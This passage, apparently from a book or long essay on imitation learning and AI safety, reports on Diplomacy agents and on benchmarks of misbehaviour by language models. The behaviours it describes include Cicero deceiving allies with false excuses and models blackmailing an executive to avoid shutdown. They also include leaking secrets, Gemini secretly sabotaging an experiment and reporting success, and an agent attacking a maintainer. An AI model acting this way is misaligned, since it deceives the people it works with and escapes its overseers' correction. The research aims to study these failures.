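Jacob and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the divergence from the anchor is at most about D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. With scores between 0 and 1, this bound is 10 nats at λ = 0.1, so an agent could always take an action that people take once in 22,000 times. At λ = 0.001 the bound is 1,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing. In practice, their Diplomacy agent was also restricted more strictly, because it considered at most 30 actions per player on each turn, all among the imitator's most likely, and never took an action outside that list, however well it might have scored.

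### Imitators that play worse than people

ChessFormer beat the weak players it copied by making their random mistakes less often. Networks that imitate strong players tend to play worse than the players they copy. Maia is a family of chess networks trained to predict human moves without looking ahead. The strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays clearly below that level except in very fast games. In Go, networks trained on the games of professionals and other top players reached no higher than the middle of the expert range. A likely reason is that strong players look many moves ahead and these networks do not.

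Jacob and colleagues therefore added a search to imitators of both games. For each move, the search tried 50 continuations, guided by the imitator's probabilities and by estimates of who was winning. This approximately maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, but the divergence is measured in the other direction, from human to agent, so the formula for π* does not apply exactly. With search, the imitators won more than 85% of their games against the versions without it. Up to a point, search also made them better at predicting human moves, because the people they imitated were optimizing too. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest Maia and from 57.8% to 58.5% in Go, but fell to 52.4% and 57.1% when the researchers gave the imitator's probabilities too little weight.

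In no-press Diplomacy, piKL at λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator when playing against six copies of it. At λ = 0.001, piKL was slightly stronger than a search with no penalty and predicted human orders better than that search did. Two agents trained by self-play predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders.

### Tournaments against people

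In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a version of piKL during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. They entered two variants of it and two other agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. An average player would score about 14%.

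| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a human imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of three or four points, too large to tell whether Diplodocus played better or worse than BRBot or the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is more informative, because DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where nobody needs allies, but did poorly once it had to work with people. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent.

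Human data shaped Diplodocus's predictions of other players much more than they restricted its own moves. It modeled other players with values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. At that weight, an action a thousand times rarer than another in human play is equally likely to be chosen if its expected score is only 0.0007 higher.

Zijlstra's account of playing against Diplodocus fits this, since the agent had lost some of the caution that human players show. As Germany, usually an army power, it built fleets and staked everything on France not attacking. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland and later won it back. Zijlstra says experienced players learn not to commit so heavily, and he was reluctant to copy the German opening even though he thought it would improve his average result.

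Diplodocus could still betray other players. In one game, playing Italy, it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres and then signalled friendship by repeatedly supporting his units when this had no tactical use. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

### Cicero and its messages

Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, also negotiates in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes how it combines a planner with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner uses piKL to predict the other players' actions, with an anchor that depends on what they have said. It then chooses the single action with the highest Q(a) + λ ln τ(a), where λ = 0.003. An agent following this rule in the invented position above would attack the ally every time.

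Meta AI (2022) explains why imitation alone was not enough. Suppose an opponent falsely writes that Cicero has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In the training data, such messages appear only after a real agreement, so an imitator might make the move even when it is a serious blunder. An agent that plans can calculate that the move would hurt its position and reject it.

In late 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once. Nobody wrote during a game that they thought they were playing an AI, although one player expressed suspicion afterwards.

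Meta's researchers described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. To train the model that links messages to moves, they used games in which a lie detector had found no deception about orders. During play, the planner gave the language model the moves Cicero currently intended to make, and the language model wrote messages to match. Filters then removed messages that contradicted the plan or made it less likely to succeed.

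Under this design, Cicero could still mislead an ally in several ways. It revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a statement could be true when Cicero sent it and false by the end of the turn. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. Statements about later turns were even less tied to the plan, because they were based on moves from a human-imitation model rather than the planner.

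According to Zijlstra, the filters also silenced Cicero when it was about to attack an ally, because every honest message would have given the attack away and was therefore rejected. On the turn after a move that an ally disliked, Cicero would often apologize for not having seen the ally's message in time, an excuse that people in the training data often gave after a silence. Allies often accepted it and went on working with Cicero. The excuse was false, but the design did not prevent it because the honesty rules covered planned moves, not explanations of past ones.

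Peter Park, a co-author of a 2024 paper on AI deception in the journal *Patterns*, told Courthouse News that his team had found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players". Examples can show that Cicero deceived people, but comparing it with human players requires counting how often each deceived others.

### How often Cicero and people broke their word

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) supplied such counts from 24 games, with over 200 hours of human play. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The researchers told the players that AI agents were present. Before each negotiation, the players recorded the moves they planned. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

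A program translated messages into specific moves. It counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move but did not make it, and persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

| Sender and receiver | Broken commitments | Sender marked as a lie | Receiver thought it a lie | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 53 of 6,960 messages (0.8%) | not recorded | 1,005 (14.4%) | 10.9% |
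| Cicero to Cicero | 77 of 13,319 (0.6%) | not recorded | not recorded | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 63 of 5,151 (1.2%) | 273 | not recorded | 8.6% |
| People to people | 35 of 2,276 (1.5%) | 45 | 162 (7.1%) | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its word about half as often per message as people did, but it wrote about twice as many messages per game. Each copy of Cicero therefore broke nearly the same number of commitments per game as each person, about 1.3 compared with 1.4. People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, though they were poor judges and correctly identified only five of the lies that other people told them.

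The counts are rough. In a check of about 4,800 messages, the program flagged 39 broken commitments, but experts agreed with only 20 of them, and it missed 8 others. More importantly, it looked only for specific moves, so it could not detect false promises of alliance, which were a common kind of human lie, or Cicero's silences and false excuses. The study is good evidence that Cicero seldom announced one move and made another, but it offers little evidence about the subtler deception that Zijlstra describes.

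Meta's claim and Park's are therefore compatible. Cicero can be honest in more than 99% of its messages and still deceive an ally once in a typical game, and one betrayal at the right moment can decide the result.

The study also found that people who knew AI agents were playing could identify them fairly well by the end of a game, with an F-score, which combines missed and false identifications, of 0.81 out of 1. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though it held 59% of the places. Its messages added little to its strength, at least against copies of itself. Being able to send messages about moves, rather than random ones from old games, gained it about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France rather than Russia gained it 2.8. Experts in Meta's own tests judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, so co-author Jonathan May is too harsh when he calls its talk "garbage"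 that does not reflect what it is doing (USC Viterbi, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024).

### General language models at the same table

More recent agents are not anchored to human Diplomacy games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025) tested general-purpose language models on the full game without special training. Another model identified their promises and checked them against the next set of orders. On average, the four models tracked this way broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises.

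These rates are not comparable with Cicero's, because they are shares of promises rather than of all messages. The models broke promises of support most often, between 66% and 76% of the time, and kept most promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that the models understood which promises would put them at a disadvantage. But some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, since the models got support orders wrong more often than any other kind, and staying neutral requires no order.

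*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that over 98% of language models' negotiation messages matched their stated objectives. This does not contradict the high rate of broken promises, because a model's messages can be consistent with its aims even if it fails to do what it promised. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the reward model from Cicero's planner to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

### Human play includes betrayal

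By staying close to human play, the Diplomacy agents followed enough human conventions for people to understand them and ally with them. DORA had not learned to do this through self-play. But the penalty draws an agent towards whatever people do, and Diplomacy players betray their allies. Raising λ until Cicero became a pure imitator would have brought its rate of deception closer to the human rate, but would not have made it honest.

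Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, most likely because its designers did not rely on imitation alone. They left out training examples that looked deceptive, based its messages on its plans and filtered out contradictions. Its apology for supposedly not seeing a message came from behaviour they had left to imitation.

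## Language-model agents that seek power and blackmail

Diplomacy players betray their allies, which the game allows. Outside games, people lie to colleagues, cheat on their taxes and blackmail each other, and a few have seized power over whole countries. If people in a given situation would do such a thing with probability h, an exact copy will do it with the same probability, and selection for success can raise that to as much as h/q for a quantilizer. The objection to imitation is that matching the human rate is not good enough if h is high in the situations where the agent works. Developers also usually want better results than an average person gets, which gives them a reason to select for success.

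### Asking for a successful person

The wording of a prompt can do the selecting. Suppose that 2% of managers are ruthless, in the sense that they would threaten a colleague if it paid. Suppose also that 10% of ruthless managers become very successful, compared with 1% of the others. The ruthless share of very successful managers is then

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.17.

A language model that continues a text by "a very successful manager" should therefore write as a ruthless manager about 17% of the time, up from 2%. This is accurate imitation, because 17% of the people who fit the description are ruthless.

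Conditioning on success has the same kind of cap as a quantilizer. Only 1.18% of managers in the example are very successful, so a trait can be at most 1/0.0118, or about 85, times as common among them as among managers in general. Ruthlessness is 8.5 times as common among very successful managers.

Asking for someone who is good as well as capable, as in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, helps to the extent that the word "good" correlates with good conduct in the training text. If writers describe 99% of the decent successful managers and half of the ruthless ones as good, the ruthless share falls to 9% among those described as good, which is still more than four times the share among all managers.

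The effect can also go the other way. If companies usually fired ruthless managers early, asking a model for a successful one would produce a character gentler than the average manager. If Markus Zijlstra is right that lies in Diplomacy work only when players use them sparingly, the best players may not be the most deceitful.

People make a similar selection when they choose someone to act for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw what each candidate agent had previously reported, then picked one to report die rolls on their behalf. Higher reports earned more money. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and could choose one without having to ask it to cheat.

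### Text games with labelled harms

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether agents that pursue rewards also behave worse. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with about 572,000 scenes (Pan, 2026, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*). In each scene, the agent reads some text and picks an action from a list. It earns points for achievements that the games' authors chose. GPT-4 labelled the scenes for harm to other characters, uses of power and 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and theft. The table gives average results on 30 test games, with harm scaled so that an agent picking at random scores 100.

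| Agent | Share of possible points | Power | Harm to others' wellbeing | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 35.2% | 108 | 110 | 108 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.4% | 96 | 95 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 27.4% | 99 | 98 | 90 |
| GPT-4, told to behave ethically | 24.7% | 96 | 94 | 82 |

The agent trained for reward earned the most points and did the most harm. In one jungle adventure, killing a villain called Renfrew is worth 20 points. Given the ethical instruction, GPT-4 noticed this but gave up the points and kicked his legs from under him instead. Agents do not always have to give up points to avoid harm, because about 77% of the points in the games come from achievements that do not inherently conflict with morality.

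The results are only weak evidence for the case for imitation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not pure imitators, because they had been through post-training and their prompts told them to collect achievements. The other agent had 50,000 steps of practice. Pan also chose the 30 test games because agents trained for reward behaved badly in them, so the gap is probably smaller in the other games. The comparison included no human players, so nobody can tell whether GPT-4 lies more or less than a person would.

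People wrote every action on the list, so even a maximizer that cared only about points was limited to actions a writer had thought of. The extreme actions that make maximizers dangerous were mostly unavailable. The power score is also broader than power-seeking in the usual sense. It adds up physical energy, money, social influence and effects on other people's wellbeing, and it counts good effects as well as bad ones.

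Later work mostly uses the benchmark to test ways of restraining agents. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) steers them while they play instead of retraining them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines an agent's estimate of each action's value with ethical scores from separate overseers. In the game *Pendragon Rising*, this method cut the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. But it needs a safe baseline action in every scene. The experiment used the action with the fewest violations according to the benchmark's labels, which an agent in a real office would not have.

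### The Summit Bridge experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) provides the best-known evidence of language models behaving like unscrupulous employees. In one scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails reveal that the company is adopting a more global strategy, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut Alex down that day and replace it with a system that has the opposite goals. They also reveal that Johnson is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4 threatened to tell his wife and the board unless he cancelled the 5 p.m. shutdown.

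The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. They then removed parts of the scenario one at a time. In one variant, Alex has no assigned goal and the replacement has the same priorities, so only the threat remains. To test a goal conflict without a threat, they used a different temptation, a request for confidential defence blueprints from a supposed rival company that shares Alex's goal. The table shows seven of the models.

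| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, in one of 100 runs. Across eight different goals in the blueprint scenario, Claude Opus 4's rate of leaking ranged from 2%, for putting ethical principles first, to 84%, for individual autonomy. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

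These percentages come from a scenario that the researchers kept revising to make two Claude models misbehave, so they don't estimate how often models blackmail people at work. The researchers also removed the decent alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive could not be reached, and Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers. Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, relays a test result suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line in Alex's instructions about its ability to continue pursuing its goals.

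Small changes in wording had a large effect on some smaller models as well. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* added three lines to the prompt telling the model that all strategies were acceptable and that it should not hold back. The blackmail rate of Ministral 8B rose from 18% to 68%, and that of Gemma 3 12B from 28% to 61%. Three other models stayed at 0% or 1%. The added lines come close to an explicit instruction to be ruthless, whereas the prompt for a successful manager brings in ruthlessness as a side effect.

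### What people do when cheating pays

We can't say whether Claude Opus 4 behaved worse than a person would without knowing what people do in Alex's position, and none of these experiments tested people. Anthropic notes that human insider threats are rare, but few employees ever face dismissal within hours while knowing their boss's secret, so the rarity of such crimes is weak evidence about h in that situation.

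The closest measured comparison is a study of cheating for small sums. Köbis and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit. A model that imitated these people would therefore be honest or dishonest depending on whether its training data recorded them reporting or delegating.

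The researchers then passed written instructions from one group of participants to human agents and to four language models. The human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though complying earned them more. The models carried out about 95% in the die-rolling task and 60% in a similar task about tax evasion. So these models did not inherit the human rate of refusal. Their obedience may come from post-training. Köbis and colleagues suggest that stronger optimization for pleasing users could explain why ethical reminders restrained the newer models less than they restrained GPT-4.

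### Where the blackmail came from

One explanation is that the models copied human self-interest. A critic of the Summit Bridge experiments argued that many sane people would do what the models did, and compared the scenario to giving a model a trolley problem and then accusing it of murder. One of the researchers agreed that many people would, but said their only reason would be self-preservation, a motive he or she considered fine in people but frightening in an AI.

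Research on Claude's internal workings gives this explanation some support. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training a model to act like a human-like character may lead it to develop internal machinery resembling human emotions. The Decoder reports that the model in the study blackmailed the executive in 22% of test cases, and that a pattern of activity linked to desperation rose sharply as it did so. Blackmail became more frequent when researchers strengthened that pattern and less frequent when they strengthened one linked to calm. The full paper, in Transformer Circuits Thread, cautions that such patterns do not imply that the model feels anything.

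Alternatively, the models may have copied fictional AIs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI usually go (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, apparently because it was further from the character Anthropic had trained. In Anthropic's work on characters learned from text, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, and the model filled in paperclips, the standard goal of AIs in stories about takeover. The same work cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of malign AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding benign ones made it behave better.

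If this explanation is right, the demonstrators are partly fictional, and h is a rate in stories rather than in offices. The difference is large because a story that mentions an affair early will probably use it later, while most real affairs in company email never lead to blackmail. Anthropic warned of this "Chekhov's gun" effect, since the prompts placed all the incriminating facts close together. A model could therefore predict text perfectly and still commit blackmail far more often than humans do. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, though, because human authors usually give fictional AIs human motives.

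Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 behaved this way because of a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without the tools that an agent like Alex uses, so in their view the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it acted as an agent. They had also considered whether the safety training had rewarded such behaviour by accident, or whether training for ability had generalized badly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that when a small model went through post-training focused on safety data, its rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off.

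This counts against safety training as the cause of the problem. It is weaker evidence about training for ability, which was not the focus of that run. Claude turned to sabotage after researchers trained it to cheat on coding tasks, so rewards can produce similar behaviour, even if they didn't in this case.

Lastly, the models may have recognized a test. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, and collected 500 responses. It said the situation was real in 21.4% of them, and blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of those. It said it was in an evaluation in 64.8%, and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. If the model were playing along with an obvious test, one would expect more blackmail when it said it was in an evaluation, not less. The result also suggests that tests may underestimate misconduct in real use. But a model's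 stated reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour, and asking the question lowered the blackmail rate. Even if Claude had blackmailed Johnson every time it gave no verdict, the overall rate would have been under 30%, compared with the original 96%.

The behaviour most likely came from pretraining and persisted because of the gap in safety training. Changing the AI's name affected the behaviour, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone and suggests that the model was imitating characters it learned from text.

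### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misconduct through more imitation. They generated scenarios similar to the test, kept about 10,000 responses in which Claude avoided misconduct, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce them. Its average rate of misconduct across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for avoiding misconduct, the rate fell to 3%.

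This matters for behaviour cloning in general. Both sets of examples recorded the same decision, but the first set, like the trader's record, left out the reasons for it. Including the reasons made the model more likely to learn the character behind the actions.

An even less direct method reduced misconduct to the same low level with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was higher, at 19%.

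In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This fits the theory that the model had learned its bad behaviour from fiction, but it doesn't prove it, since good examples could help whatever the cause. Language models wrote the stories and the advice, so the demonstrators in these experiments were no longer people.

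According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models in blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios in 2026. It found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models behaved harmfully at rates of 0% to 1%, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2, however, had a rate of 100% in the murder scenario.

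However, a perfect score on a well-known test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved on the test after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models for new failures. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent on an experiment after objecting that the experiment might remove an AI's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and reported a successful run. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and ten other models never did, although most of them sometimes intervened openly without permission.

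Lynch and colleagues also describe a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer maintaining the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### How far human checks would hold

A model that inherits these vices still doesn't behave like a maximizer. Claude's threat to Johnson demanded only that he cancel the shutdown. Without a threat or a goal conflict, the models left his affair alone, whereas a maximizer with almost any long-term goal would have had a reason to save the secret for later use. An explicit rule also made blackmail much less frequent, although it did not change Alex's goal.

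Human wrongdoing is usually limited in scale, and societies have had a long time to develop defences against it. Johnson, for example, could respond to blackmail by confessing to his wife or calling the police. Audits, courts and competitors restrain people with ordinary human abilities and motives, so they should work better against a copy of such a person than against a strategy no human would think of. Anthropic similarly argues that if dangerous behaviour comes from human-like traits such as ambition or resentment, researchers studying a model's internals know what to look for and can find plenty of examples in human text.

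One of these checks worked in the sabotaged experiment. The fictional project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data, and Gemini admitted that it had not. But the check depended on someone asking the right question, and it would be of little use against an agent that already had total control.

Many checks also depend on people refusing to take part. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it from investors. GPT-5.5 wrote to an investor without mentioning the payment and removed it from the company's records, but refused to falsify the board minutes. In other runs it recognized the fraud earlier and either refused to send the misleading notice or warned the investors.

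Suppose a fraud needs three accomplices who decide independently. If each complies 40% of the time, the upper figure for people in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, all three comply about 6% of the time. With models that comply 95% of the time, this rises to 86%. The researchers also tried six kinds of warning in the die-rolling task. Cheating stopped being the usual response in all four models only when the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting, and someone has to foresee the particular form of cheating to write that ban.

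## Imitators run for long periods, at high speed or in many copies

The blackmail tests ended after a few emails, but a company that replaced staff with imitators would run them for months, probably in large numbers and faster than people work. An imitator that behaves like a person for an hour may not keep doing so for a year, and a thousand copies of one person may not behave like a thousand different people.

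### How small errors grow

Suppose a copy departs from the trader's choice in 1 of every 100 situations the trader encounters. If each departure led to one bad trade and nothing else, 100 decisions would include one bad trade on average. But a departure can take the copy into situations its training data doesn't cover, where it is more likely to go wrong again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps.

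To derive their bound, assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the copy's chance of departing from the demonstrator at each of T steps, measured in situations the demonstrator reaches, and let ε be their average. Until its first departure, the copy is in the same situations as the demonstrator would be, so the chance that the first departure comes at step t is at most εₜ. From then on, at worst, every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the demonstrator, and there are T − t + 1 of those. Adding up over all steps,

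extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ εₜ = T²ε.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100 bad steps. That is every step, so the bound rules nothing out. The actual number depends on how well the copy recovers from errors. The table gives the expected number of bad steps at a 1% error rate under different assumptions. The middle case follows a formula from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) for predicting a sequence in which each output depends on the previous one.

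| Steps | Recovers at once | Stays wrong until a second error cancels the first | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 901 |

When the run lengthens from 10 to 100 steps, the copy that recovers makes ten times as many errors, and the others make 55 to 70 times as many. The growth then slows because the copies approach their maximum error rate, which is 100% if they never recover and 50% if a second error cancels the first.

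Compounding errors weaken the reassurance that an advanced imitator is very unlikely to make many rare slips in a row. Ten one-in-a-million slips in a row are practically impossible if they are independent, but they are not independent if the first makes the second more likely. Still, there is no particular reason to expect compounding errors to lead an imitator towards power or money. Most would just make it incompetent, unless a planner deliberately steers it into unfamiliar situations.

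### When the growth is only linear

Ross and Bagnell's bound uses the copy's error rate in the demonstrator's situations. Ross and colleagues get a better bound by using its error rate in the situations the copy itself reaches. Their bound depends on u, the most that one departure can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the copy does the first part of a task and the demonstrator finishes it, giving the copy one more step adds at most u times its chance of departing at that step. Over T steps, the extra cost is therefore at most uTε, where ε is the copy's average chance of departing per step. If u is 3, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3 to the total cost.

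Engineers cannot measure this second error rate from a record of the demonstrator's own work. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, they get it by having the demonstrator label every situation the copy reached with the right action. They then add those labels to the data and retrain the copy. After enough rounds, the data cover both the copy's typical situations and the demonstrator's. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to teach a program to steer in a kart-racing game from a person's corrections.

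Correction helps only where recovery is possible. A bankrupt trader can't trade back to solvency, however good the advice, so u is about as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, questioning the demonstrator gives no improvement over plain behaviour cloning.

Plain cloning can also do better than the old bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which developers use to pretrain language models. Adding this loss over the steps of a run gives the loss for the whole run, so training fits the distribution of complete runs. A copy that went wrong at 1% of steps would go wrong somewhere in most 100-step demonstrations, and training would penalize it. If the demonstrator never varies, and the model uses one rule at every step and can represent the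 demonstrator exactly, the performance gap between copy and demonstrator grows only linearly with the length of the run. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did not do relatively worse on longer tasks.

But people vary, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when demonstrators choose partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to the one above. A network may also be unable to represent a person exactly, either because it is too small or because the person knows things it never sees, such as what a colleague said on the phone. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that error can then grow with length again, even if the network could represent a good approximation. No method that scores predictions one step at a time can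 avoid this in general, and the method they know of that avoids it is impractical to compute. The problem is worse for robots when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. Error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), and longer demonstrations don't help.

The KL divergence between human and copy adds up over a run, so a small divergence per decision can become large. A divergence of 0.002 nats per decision, the figure in Cohen's design that asks the human when unsure, comes to 0.2 nats over 100 decisions. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event in the run can then differ between human and copy by at most √(0.2/2), or 32 percentage points. Over 1,000 decisions the limit reaches 100 points and no longer restricts the difference. The match rates for chess and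 Diplomacy imitators also describe single decisions, and they are not error rates, since two people in the same position often choose differently. Testing whether a copy still behaves like a human over a year requires comparing whole runs.

### Language models that copy their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how accurately language models carry out a long task made up of very easy steps. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models tested without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

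At a constant accuracy p per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without error, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The models did worse than that because their accuracy fell as they went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen number of wrong totals. When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals, and larger models were no less affected by them.

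People usually get better at a task with practice. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the models get worse because they were trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another. If so, the model is still imitating accurately, but its own mistakes have led it to imitate a careless person, much as a request for a very successful manager leads it to imitate a ruthless one.

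Models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected by earlier mistakes. In a single turn, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Developers train such reasoning largely with rewards, so moving away from imitation probably fixed this failure of imitation. The kind of record a model keeps also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a counter reliably in a setting where the running total had failed. The counter only went up by one, and the model wrote it down and read it back at each step.

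### A vending machine run by a language model

Running a small shop is closer to real work. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. It had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula based on price, weather and day of the week determined sales. The model running the machine could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, but it could keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person also did the task for five hours through a chat window.

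| Agent | Average final worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, still selling at the end |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

In its best run, Claude tracked each product's average sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it wrongly thought an order had arrived and could not stock the machine. It also misremembered the rules and believed the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that did not exist. It then announced that the business was closed, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of the account, it tried to contact the FBI.

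Any shopkeeper might make the first mistake, but the later behavior is harder to recognize as human. A person with an empty machine and an order on the way would probably wait a day, check the storeroom, and eventually notice how odd the emails had become. But each of Claude's messages plausibly follows the one before, so this may be another case of a model continuing its own record. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up. In less dramatic failures, o3-mini did little for long stretches except wait for the next day, and Claude wrote a summary every evening that it never reread.

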